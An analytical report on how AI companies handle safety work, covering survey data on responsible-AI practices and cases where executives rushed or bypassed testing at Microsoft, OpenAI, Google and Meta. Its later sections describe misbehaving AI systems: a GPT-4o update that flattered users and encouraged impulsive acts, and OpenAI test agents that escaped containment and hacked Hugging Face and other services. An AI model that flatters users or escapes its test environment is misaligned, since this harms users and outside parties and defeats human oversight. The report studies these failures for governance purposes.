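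Staff gained influence most quickly by pointing to the law. One interviewee said that a single lawyer calling something a legal requirement would override any amount of disagreement among executives. Staff also presented harms as product defects. A specialist in the study by Ali and colleagues said she very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers and instead offered to help them make a better product. In studies cited by Deng and colleagues, work on explaining a model's decisions gained support once customers asked for it.

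Ethics staff could have unusual freedom in a crisis. During an election or after bad press, companies let them change products quickly, and some emergency fixes became permanent projects.

All of these routes leave some harms out. A product manager working on fairness said there was "virtually no way" to get a problem fixed if it carried no near-term legal risk and fixing it would seriously hurt the product's results. Staff also struggled to justify projects that would help only a small group of users. Some teams moved so much effort into legal compliance that they neglected other work, such as giving users more control. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer call the result "minimum viable ethics", after the "minimum viable product", the most basic version of a product a company can release.

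A meal planner might give bad advice to people with a rare metabolic disorder. Too few customers have the disorder to affect the average satisfaction score, no regulation covers it, and no newspaper has written about it. A tester who finds the fault has none of the usual arguments for fixing it, no matter how ill the advice could make someone.

People can also disagree about what counts as influence. In one dispute over a generative AI product, ethics staff wanted to block certain sensitive requests and answers, but the product team considered the ability to answer such requests a selling point. The product team kept that ability and accepted the ethics staff's stricter advice on other parts of the system. The ethics staff made the product safer, but the product team chose which advice to take and rejected the advice that would have hurt the product most commercially.

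Several interviewees thought that product managers should make the final decision, because someone has to weigh a harm against a product's cost and usefulness. Limited authority is therefore not always a grievance for people who do safety work, but it becomes one when the person deciding has a strong interest in the outcome.

### What the survey of product managers can show

If ethics staff depend on product managers, the support those managers receive matters too. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product-management work, mostly in the United States, Britain and Canada. Google funded the research. The survey asked which of eight responsible practices respondents had adopted when using generative AI, and what support their employers offered.

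About 47% said they had considered data privacy and acted to protect it, 30% had tested for bias, 25% had done audits, and only 14% had done adversarial testing or red-teaming. Practices that take few resources and that one person can do alone were generally the most common.

Smith and colleagues then calculated how strongly each kind of support was associated with each practice, adjusting for company size and industry. They report the results as odds ratios, where 1 means no association.

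| Support reported by the respondent | Lowest odds ratio | Highest odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership commitment | 1.94 | 4.42 |
| Responsible-AI principles | 1.83 (data privacy) | 7.06 (responsible-AI training) |
| Policy on generative AI | 2.20 (audits) | 14.44 (adversarial testing) |

These numbers are ratios of odds, and the odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 30% of managers without committed leaders tested for bias, their odds would be 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 4.42 gives odds of 1.89, or 65% of managers. Managers with committed leaders would then be a little over twice as likely to run the test, even though their odds would be 4.42 times as high. With the lowest ratio for leadership, 1.94, the share would rise from 30% to 45%.

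Smith and colleagues write that some practices became up to fourteen times more likely, but that figure is an odds ratio, so it overstates the increase in likelihood. If 10% of managers without a policy did adversarial testing, an odds ratio of 14.44 would imply that 62% of those with a policy did, or about six times as many. The estimate is also probably imprecise, because only about 43 respondents had done this testing.

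The associations are still large, and leadership commitment was linked to all eight practices. But we can't conclude from them that leaders caused the practices, because the same person reported both the support and the practice at the same time. Someone who cares about responsible AI may be more likely both to test for bias and to notice when the chief executive mentions it. A manager who has just been through an audit will know that the company has a policy on audits, while a colleague who hasn't may wrongly say that it has none.

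Safety work could also lead to leadership support, if engineers start red-teaming on their own and leaders later endorse it. Another factor could also produce both. For example, hospitals may demand testing from a company that sells to them and push its executives to make public commitments. Adjusting for industry removes only part of that problem. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to follow companies before and after a change in leadership, or persuade a company to introduce new support in some teams earlier than in others.

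The survey also doesn't measure what companies do with bad test results, which is the outcome that matters most here. None of the eight practices it covers is delaying or cancelling a release, and it counts a respondent who ran one hurried bias test the same as one who tests every version. Leadership commitment could therefore be associated with more tests but have no effect on how companies respond to bad results.

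Clear incentives were associated with only six of the practices, including audits, bias testing and adversarial testing. They had no statistically significant association with protecting data privacy or making systems more transparent. Smith and colleagues infer that individuals can do some small tasks without a reward, but need the organisation's help with work that takes a team, tools and several weeks. The interviews support this reading. One product manager said that promotions depended on shipping products, so a colleague who stopped a launch without offering a way forward threatened people's careers.

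The interviews also revealed a gap in responsibility. Engineers and ethics staff tend to see product managers as the people who decide whether to act on a concern. The product managers saw themselves as upholding standards that their superiors had set, and some assumed that another team had already approved the product. Each group expected someone else, usually higher up, to take responsibility. A concern passed upwards in this way will be lost unless an executive has agreed to receive it, so leadership is important even if the odds ratios don't establish cause.

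### Control of staff and computing power

Executives can say they support safety work and still give it few resources. Two disputes, at Microsoft and OpenAI, show how much depends on these allocations and how hard they are for outsiders to judge.

Microsoft disbanded its ethics and society team in March 2023, during a round of 10,000 job cuts. The team had helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. The technology newsletter Platformer reported that the team had about 30 members in 2020 and about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022, which moved most of the others elsewhere in the company. According to Platformer, John Montgomery, a Microsoft vice president, told the team during the reorganisation that Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, were pressing very hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. Scott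 also co-chaired the Responsible AI Council, which staff consulted on hard questions about responsible use.

Microsoft replied that it had kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets company-wide rules. It said that over six years it had increased the number of people accountable for its principles, both in that office and in product teams. Montgomery had also said that the work was moving into product teams.

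Both accounts may be accurate. A specialist inside a product team can raise a problem during the design stage, which many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed wanted. But if she reports to the manager responsible for the launch date, she has less freedom to object than a member of a separate team would. A count of staff can't show which effect was stronger, and Microsoft did not say in its reply how many of those people spent most of their time on safety work.

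At OpenAI, the issue was computing power, which researchers need to train and test models. In July 2023 the company announced a superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over four years. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders had left. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received that share and that the company had repeatedly refused its requests for more computing power. The New Yorker reported in 2026, citing people who had worked on or closely with the team, that its share was between 1% and 2% of the company's computing power.

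OpenAI said in 2024 that it was integrating the team's work more deeply into its other research. It also told US senators that the 20% commitment had always applied to safety work across the company, not to a single team. In the original announcement, OpenAI said it expected many teams to contribute, which partly supports this claim. But it promised the computing power for controlling superintelligent AI, a much narrower purpose than safety in general, which could include blocking abusive requests to a chatbot.

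The two percentages also have different bases. OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had in July 2023, whereas the later figure is a share of the company's total. If that total grew, the percentage would fall even if OpenAI kept its promise. But growth alone could turn 20% into 2% only if OpenAI's computing power increased tenfold, and the team existed for less than a year. OpenAI could have planned to provide most of the computing power in the later years, but then the team could not have relied on getting it when they asked. Outsiders can't resolve the dispute without a record of how much computing power each project used.

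A promise with a number in it was still more useful than a general statement of support, because employees and reporters could compare it with what happened. It would have been even more useful if OpenAI had said who would receive the computing power and by when.

### Is support from the top enough?

Support from senior leaders creates teams, pays for expensive projects such as new datasets, and can make an optional review compulsory. A product manager interviewed by Smith and colleagues said that when leaders take risks seriously, everyone else feels free to raise concerns. Several people in Ahlawat and colleagues' study said sympathetic executives had helped them win safety changes that product leaders had opposed.

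But such support often doesn't extend to launch decisions. A responsible-AI researcher told Ali and colleagues that her leaders must have backed the work to some extent, or her team would not have existed. The team still lacked people to label data, compulsory reviews early in development, and the authority to insist on changes before a launch.

Suppose a chief executive sincerely tells her staff to put safety first. The head of the meal planner wants to release it in September, and his bonus depends on it. In August the safety team asks for an eight-week field test. If he agrees, he loses the bonus and has to explain the delay, while the people he protects will never know they were in danger. If he refuses, he can point to the evaluations the planner has already passed. The chief executive's statement gives the safety team a good argument, but it hasn't changed the consequences he faces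 for either choice.

She could change that by scheduling the field test before anyone announces a release date, or by basing part of his bonus on the test results. Giving the safety team the right to hold the release would also work, but the team would then need enough staff and time to avoid holding it just because of a backlog or approving it carelessly. If the team has time but no authority, the result is the three-month exercise that the applied scientist described.

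Leadership support is enough if it is defined to include everything else the work needs. A defender could justify that definition by arguing that all of these remedies are in an executive's power, so an executive who withholds them was never truly committed. But employees and outsiders have to judge the support before they know how it will turn out. They would learn more from what happened to the career of the last manager who delayed a launch over a bad test result than from a speech or a set of principles, because an executive gives up almost nothing by offering those.

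## When have executives cut testing short or gone around it?

Executives at Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Meta have faced claims that they weakened safety work to release a product or make it more attractive. In some cases, a company gave users access to a system without a review that its own rules required. In others, executives gave testers too little time, released a product despite staff warnings, or rejected staff advice on what a product should be allowed to do.

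The evidence ranges from sworn testimony to remarks by people whose names reporters withheld.

| Case | What executives reportedly did | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bing chatbot in India, late 2022 | Tested a model on the public without the required review | Former OpenAI employees, one of them under oath; Microsoft's revised account |
| OpenAI model, reportedly GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | Said, wrongly, that lawyers had exempted it from review | Sworn testimony |
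| Google's Bard, March 2023 | Released it against reviewers' advice | Unnamed employees and internal messages |
| Meta's companion chatbots, 2024 | Rejected stricter protections for minors | Internal messages in a court filing |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o, May 2024 | Left one week for safety tests | Unnamed employees; partly confirmed by OpenAI |
| OpenAI's o3, April 2025 | Gave some testers less than a week | Unnamed testers |
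| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Released it despite testers' doubts | OpenAI's own account |

### How Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before the public could use them. Microsoft told the British government in 2023 that the two companies had set up the board's processes in 2021 and had agreed on capability thresholds. A model that reached a threshold needed a review before its first release or its use in another product. The reviewers' job included finding out what the model could do.

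In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. OpenAI did not announce GPT-4 until March 2023.

Users in India were complaining about Bing's chatbot around the same time. Fortune (2023) traced one complaint to 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Semafor found a post on a Microsoft forum by a user whom the chatbot had called "irrelevant and doomed". Another user wrote that Microsoft should either remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative who answered seemed not to know what the users meant and asked whether the problem involved Bing.

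Microsoft released its Bing chatbot to a limited number of users in February 2023. Within days, it told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that its name was Sydney, that it loved him and that he was unhappily married. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, said that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

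Microsoft had carried out a field test but overlooked some of what it found. Users had posted complaints on a support forum, but complaints are useful to a company only if they reach someone who can change the product.

The complaints may not have been about GPT-4. Microsoft told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature, based on earlier models, in India since late 2020. Someone who encountered a hostile chatbot in November 2022 may have been using one of those models.

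The missing approval became public in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, described it to The New York Times (reprinted in the NZ Herald). He had been told that Microsoft started the test without the board's approval. He also said that the board did nothing to stop a wider release after it learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely. His account was partly second-hand, and he said only that some OpenAI employees believed the chatbot contained GPT-4.

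Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied it, saying that the India tests had not used any OpenAI model and that a predecessor to the safety board had approved the first release based on GPT-4 in early 2023. The mention of a "predecessor" in 2023 is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement that the joint board's processes dated from 2021. At the time, though, Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* gave the denial weight, pointing out that the claim about the India tests was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article and that Microsoft disputed it.

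Microsoft later changed its account, telling The New York Times that Bing had run a small test in India that included results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4, and that the safety board had not reviewed the test beforehand. Shaw may have based his earlier denial on what colleagues had told him, but the reversal shows that a spokesman's first denial does not always settle a dispute.

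None of these accounts names the person at Microsoft who approved the test. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal, says that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, failed to tell OpenAI's directors that Microsoft had run the test without approval.

### Does it matter if the model was harmless?

Rosie Campbell testified about the India test in May 2026 in Musk v. Altman, the lawsuit in which OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk accused the company's leaders of abandoning its charitable mission to enrich themselves. Campbell had worked on the OpenAI team that studied the risks of artificial general intelligence, and left after the company told her at the end of 2024 that it was dissolving the team (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

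Campbell testified that the model in the India test posed no great risk. She worried about the precedent, because once its models became more powerful, OpenAI would need safety processes that people reliably followed.

Her argument is strong even if nobody in India was harmed. Staff can always make a case for skipping the review of a model they expect to pass. But if they skip it every time, the board reviews only models that already worry someone and loses its chance to find dangers nobody had thought of.

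It is reasonable to have a lighter procedure for small tests. A defender of Microsoft could argue that they are an easy way to find faults, and that requiring a full review before each one would discourage companies from running them. But that doesn't excuse starting a test without telling the board, which could have set the terms of a lighter procedure only if it knew about the test.

OpenAI warned Microsoft that it might take time to reduce the Bing chatbot's inaccurate and strange answers, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report from June 2023. Microsoft went ahead with the launch. The Decoder found contradictions between the launch and Microsoft's published rules for responsible AI, but also suggested a defence, that large models may benefit society only if companies develop them together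 with society. This argument for letting the public try an unfinished system is less persuasive because Microsoft had not read the complaints from India before the launch.

### What Altman said about safety reviews

Two other accounts involving the Deployment Safety Board concern Altman's honesty about its decisions. In the earlier one, from the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, according to Hagey's reporting. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one.

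The later account comes from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. The court played her recorded testimony on 6 May 2026. Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, reports that Altman had told Murati that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. When a lawyer asked Murati whether she believed Altman was telling the truth when he said this, she answered "no".

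Hagey had earlier identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. In Hagey's account, Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who denied saying so.

Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. Murati's answer doesn't establish that, because she was describing what Altman told her. Even if his statement about the lawyers was false, the review could still have taken place, particularly if she found out in time that it was false.

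Molo also described his version of events to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers had hired. Schizer testified that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His view of the principle resembles Campbell's, but it adds no evidence about what happened, because he was assuming that Molo would prove his facts.

If Murati's account is right, whether a model got a review could depend on who relayed the lawyers' opinion. She was senior enough to question the chief executive, but a junior engineer would probably have taken his word. A company could easily fix this by having its lawyers send every exemption to the safety board in writing.

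### How Altman and others responded

Altman testified that he believed he was trustworthy, that he had not been trying to mislead the board of directors, and that he felt bad about the "misunderstandings" between them, according to KTVU's *Live updates* from the courtroom. His lawyers accused Molo in a legal brief of presenting "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations" during cross-examination, Tech Brew reported. These replies are about Altman's character and intentions and don't settle what he told Murati about the lawyers.

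Zico Kolter, an AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in August 2024, testified that he had not seen the company put profit ahead of safety. He said about 200 people there worked on safety. Kolter knows OpenAI's current processes well, but he arrived after the events Murati described.

Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports Murati's complaint that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another. Yet she had wanted him to remain chief executive in 2023 because she feared that OpenAI would fall apart. This makes it less likely that she complained simply because she wanted him gone, although she now runs a competing AI company.

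Other witnesses described a wider problem with the information the board received. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, said they had come to doubt whether they could trust what he told them. Shivon Zilis, another former director, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI released ChatGPT without any communication with the board. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she is not a neutral witness.

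Musk is not neutral either, since his company xAI competes with OpenAI. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) concluded from the testimony that no head of an AI company can easily claim to be more ethical than his rivals. Josh Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, testified that in 2018 he challenged Musk's plan to race towards artificial general intelligence as unsafe, and that Musk called him a jackass.

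### What the verdict did and did not decide

On 18 May 2026, a nine-member federal jury in Oakland took less than two hours to find that Musk had filed his lawsuit too late. The jury's verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal.

The verdict therefore decided a question of timing. The jury made no finding on whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable mission, whether Altman had misled Murati or the directors, or whether any model had skipped a safety review. OpenAI's win doesn't mean that the jury rejected the testimony about safety.

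Even a decision on the merits might not have answered these questions, because Musk's claims were for breach of a charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Nobody asked the jury to rule on a particular model's release. Safety reviews came up as evidence of how OpenAI's leaders behaved.

The remaining evidence consists of sworn statements, which deserve more weight than anonymous remarks because a witness who lies under oath risks prosecution. Lawyers' assertions, including Molo's claim about GPT-4 Turbo, deserve less weight than sworn statements. The judge reminded the jurors that attorneys' questions and statements are not facts.

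### One week for GPT-4o

In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had followed every required step in testing GPT-4o but left too little time for the work. OpenAI had released the model, which handles text, images and speech, that May. According to the article, which the Sun Journal reprinted, the company's leaders had set the launch date, and staff squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet it.

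GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework. Three people familiar with the matter said anonymously that members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. Before testing began, the company had invited employees to a party to celebrate the product.

A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, agreed that the timing had been "squeezed" but said a week was enough to complete the tests. He said his team had held dry runs and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to start as soon as the model was ready, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. He also said he had warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to study the results.

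In April, he and company leaders, including Murati, had agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The plan was sensible because it would have let the company keep its launch date without releasing a model that had failed, but it could only work if the testers found the danger within the week.

OpenAI spokeswoman Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners", though it recognised that the launch had been stressful and it would allow more time in future. The preparedness team member said his colleagues had agreed afterwards not to do it that way again.

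The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that the first test results, based on incomplete data, had indicated GPT-4o was safe enough to release, but that a later analysis found it more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. In its safety report that August, OpenAI rated the model's persuasiveness as only just "medium", a level at which its framework permitted release. If that rating was right, the company would have learned more from longer testing before the launch, but could still have released the model.

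### From months to days

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI staff and outside groups had days to assess new models, where they had previously had months, according to eight people familiar with the company's testing. Some testers of o3, a model designed to reason through difficult problems, had less than a week. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that they had been given six months, and that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months.

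Former employees also objected that OpenAI sometimes tested an earlier version of a model than the one it released. A change made after testing could then add a danger that the tests could not have caught.

OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. It said the earlier versions were basically identical to the models it released. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

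METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, provided some evidence on the record when OpenAI released o3 later that month. It wrote that it had carried out its own evaluation in a relatively short time and with only simple supporting software, and that more effort might have drawn better performance from the model. Such a test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but it is weaker evidence that the model lacks one.

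A simple calculation shows how much the dispute over efficiency matters. Suppose testers take two months on average to find a certain dangerous capability, with the same chance of finding it each day until they do. They would have a 95% chance of finding it in six months but only an 11% chance in a week. If automation let them work ten times as fast, their chance in a week would rise to 69%, still well below their chance in six months with the slower method.

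Automated prompts can search for known dangers very quickly, and a company that has tested several similar models knows better where to look. Automation probably helps less in finding unexpected abilities, which a person may notice only after using a model for weeks. To judge OpenAI's claim, outsiders would need to know what its testers found in the shorter period and what problems surfaced after release.

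### The reviewers who objected to Bard

Google employees tested the company's chatbot, Bard, before its release on 21 March 2023, and many disliked the results. Citing internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former employees, Bloomberg reported in April that one tester had called Bard "a pathological liar". Another said its advice on landing a plane would lead to a crash, and another said its answers about scuba diving could cause serious injury or death. In February, an employee had asked colleagues in an internal message not to launch Bard, and nearly 7,000 people had viewed the message.

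Google was under pressure from ChatGPT, which had become very popular within weeks. Bloomberg reported that in December 2022, Jen Gennai, who led the team that reviewed products against Google's AI principles, told colleagues that some compromises might be necessary to release products faster. Google scored each product's readiness for release in several categories. Child safety still required a perfect score, but Gennai suggested that around 80 or 85% might be enough for fairness.

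In March, members of Gennai's team warned in a risk evaluation that Bard wasn't ready and could cause harm. People familiar with the process told Bloomberg that Gennai overruled the team members. The New York Times, citing two people familiar with the process, had earlier reported that the reviewers recommended blocking the release, and that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks.

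Gennai disputed this. She told The New York Times that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and had added risks to the document. She told Bloomberg that the decision had not been hers alone, and that senior leaders from product, research and business had studied the analysis and approved a limited, experimental launch with disclaimers and stronger safeguards.

Gennai also said that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to say whether it should go ahead. This may have been Google's rule, but it let executives limit the advice they received about releasing a product by calling it an experiment. If senior leaders saw the document without the recommendation, they would have known about the risks but not that the people who had studied them most closely thought Bard should wait.

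There is a reasonable case for the launch itself, because Google used a waiting list and initially offered Bard only in the United States and Britain. Fewer people saw its mistakes than if it had appeared on the main search page. But a disclaimer does little for someone who follows bad diving advice. Whether the limited launch was responsible depends on which faults Google fixed beforehand, and the accounts of the dispute don't include that information.

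### When users liked the wrong model

OpenAI has described a case in which it overruled its testers and regretted it. On 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT overly flattering. The model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, and in early May it published an account of what had gone wrong.

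OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update had looked good. The company had also run an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of people who had the existing version. The results suggested that users liked the new version. However, some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were worried about its tone and style but had not specifically identified flattery, and OpenAI had no evaluation for flattery in its release process.

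OpenAI had to weigh favourable numbers against a vague unease about the update. It released the update and later wrote that this was the wrong call. It did not say which executive made the decision.

A test with real users can fail if it measures the wrong thing. People tend to enjoy flattery, so a test of which version they prefer may reward the fault that makes a model harmful. One of OpenAI's training changes also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, which the company thought had weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. The same preference could therefore help cause the fault during training and hide it during testing.

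NIST's field testers reported more than whether they liked a system. A similar test of the GPT-4o update might have included conversations in which a user proposed a bad idea, and trained annotators could have recorded how often the chatbot encouraged it.

OpenAI could have delayed the update for a few days while it turned the complaint about tone into something it could measure, though a company can't stop every release because one tester has a bad feeling. Testers will often disagree, and some will dislike any change. OpenAI has since said that it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch even when it can't measure them perfectly. That gives testers' judgment more weight, but someone still has to decide when a doubt is serious enough to block a launch.

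### Meta's rules on chatbots and minors

At Meta, the dispute was over the rules its chatbots should follow. In January 2026, New Mexico's attorney general released internal emails and messages that his office had obtained in a lawsuit against the company. He alleged that Meta, driven by its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had rejected its safety staff's recommendations and failed to protect children from sexual conversations with the chatbots.

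The messages date from early 2024, when Meta was developing chatbots that could act as companions, including romantic ones. Safety staff objected to several features. In January, Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, argued against letting adults have romantic conversations with chatbots that played characters under 18. Antigone Davis, Meta's global head of safety, agreed.

According to a summary of a February meeting, Zuckerberg wanted Meta to be less restrictive than staff had proposed, and to present its approach in terms of choice and avoiding censorship. In March, an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for controls that would let parents turn the chatbots off, but that leaders of the AI group had refused and said the decision was Zuckerberg's.

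Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, accused the attorney general of cherry-picking documents. He said the documents showed that Zuckerberg had given instructions to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users and to stop adults from creating romantic characters under 18. One of the February messages partly supports this claim. In it, an employee reported that Zuckerberg wanted to block explicit conversations for younger teenagers. But such a block would still allow romantic conversations, and Stone did not explain the refusal of parental controls in his reply.

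Employees, not Zuckerberg, wrote the messages in the filing, which record what they understood him to have decided. The messages are weaker evidence than his own instructions would be, because staff may have misunderstood him or managers may have used his name to end an argument. They are still stronger evidence than later recollections, since employees wrote them to each other at the time.

In August 2025, Reuters obtained Meta's written standards for its chatbots. The standards allowed a chatbot to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation but prohibited explicitly sexual descriptions of young children. Reuters reported that Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved them. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the passages allowing such conversations erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and removed them. In January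 2026, it said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version with parental controls.

Some of the people whose job was to object had signed the document, so this was not simply a case of executives overruling safety staff. Testing is also limited by the standard it applies. If a company's standard permits romantic conversation with a 13-year-old, such a conversation will pass. More testers and more time would not have helped unless someone with authority changed the standard.

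### Why leaked cases can't show how often this happens

Seven cases over about three years could mean that executives rarely interfere with safety work, or that outsiders rarely hear about it. Companies do not publish how many releases they review, how often executives grant exceptions or how often they overrule testers, so nobody can calculate from these cases how often executives interfere.

The publicly known cases are not a representative sample, because some came out through lawsuits. Musk's suit led to sworn testimony about OpenAI, and New Mexico's gave the state's attorney general access to Meta's messages. Companies that have not been sued may have similar messages that remain private.

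Employees also take a risk when they speak out. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, though he believed refusing could cost him shares worth about $1.7 million. Few people would risk that much money to report that a test had lasted one week instead of three. OpenAI said it had never taken back shares employees had already earned, and later dropped the clause from its standard paperwork.

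These differences can reverse a comparison between companies. If one company took 10 shortcuts and five became public, while a more secretive rival took 50 and two became public, the first would look worse even though the second took five times as many. OpenAI appears in five of the seven cases here, counting Microsoft's test of an OpenAI model, but that may partly reflect its lawsuits, its talkative former employees and its willingness to publish an account of the GPT-4o update. The absence of Anthropic, Amazon and xAI from the table isn't evidence that they are more careful.

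Leaks can also make executives look worse than they are. Employees who are angry about a rushed launch have more reason to call a reporter than those who had enough time to test. People who leak documents choose which ones to share, and a harmful launch attracts more attention than a rushed test of a product that worked well. Some allegations may also be wrong, so the true number of cases could be lower than the number made public.

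To find out how often executives cut testing short or go around it, researchers would need a record of every release over a fixed period, including the uneventful ones. It would show how much testing the company planned, how much it completed, who objected, who granted any exception and whether anything went wrong afterwards. Companies with formal reviews should already have most of this information, and they could publish the totals without revealing how their models work.

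## When have executives delayed or cancelled a release?

In the second half of 2026, executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta stopped or postponed work on their AI models. OpenAI did so most often, pausing training twice, delaying a model called Astra and shelving its planned successor. Most of these decisions came after OpenAI's models attacked another company's computers during a test. OpenAI had received warnings beforehand.

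### The warnings OpenAI received

Months before the attack, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, a New York Times report of 29 September by Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, describes the emails, which the newspaper had seen. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time, according to the full report, which DT Next reprinted. The employees, who spoke anonymously, said OpenAI added no security measures in response.

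Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, said the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them, but recognised "a need to move faster". He did not deny the exchange in the reply that The Times printed. The newspaper disclosed in the article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

OpenAI has acknowledged missing another warning. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company saw models escaping their closed test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) gives a similar account. In August, OpenAI also wrote that its monitoring had focused on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run or test in which models used tools. These admissions support the employees' complaint,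 but not their account of how executives responded to it.

Executives of a large company hear many warnings, and most come to nothing. If OpenAI had paused for two weeks after each of 26 warnings in a year, it would have been paused all year. But the employees' complaint was about monitoring, which the company could have improved without stopping work. OpenAI later estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it watches, which is a lot, but a company can keep working with that overhead. The escapes in May were also much stronger evidence than an employee's worry, because they showed that the test environment was not secure.

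GPT-4o's launch date left less time for testing. If the Times is right, the launch date this time also discouraged OpenAI from making the tests safe to run.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, could hack computer systems. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face and, according to Fortune (2026), four other services. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that nobody at OpenAI had directed the attack and that staff did not know about it for several days.

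OpenAI had run the models without their usual safeguards because it expected the closed environment to contain them, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Testing this way is useful because if a model refuses every request to hack something, testers learn little about what it could do for someone who got past the refusals. But without the safeguards, containment depends entirely on the test environment, so the company needs to watch such a test more closely than an ordinary one. OpenAI later said the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack.

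OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls the attack the most severe activity of its kind that the company has identified, and says that the main cause was a research model used only inside OpenAI. A stricter rule about public releases would not have helped much, because a panel that reviewed only models intended for customers would never have seen this one. The important decisions were how to run a test and whether to continue it, and OpenAI was making these long before anyone had to approve a launch.

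OpenAI employees told the Times that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, was not closely involved. This suggests that Altman, who had the final say over a risky release, had little to do with the security of the preceding tests. It doesn't establish who answered the emails or let the May evaluation continue.

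### The first pause and the delay to Astra

Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it immediately stopped running its most advanced models in its research systems on any task that let them execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. Staff then reviewed the tasks one by one. They restarted some under new controls and changed the rest before restarting them.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It held back its largest planned training run for longer, while smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. It prioritized safety research when moving work to the more secure systems.

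On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, which was not yet public, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. The company required more monitoring of the model and delayed parts of its development and release. Axios reported that a significant number of Astra projects were still on hold in the middle of the month. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company restarted the large training run on 28 August, announced on 1 September that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, and released the model on 3 September, 27 days after its initial conclusion.

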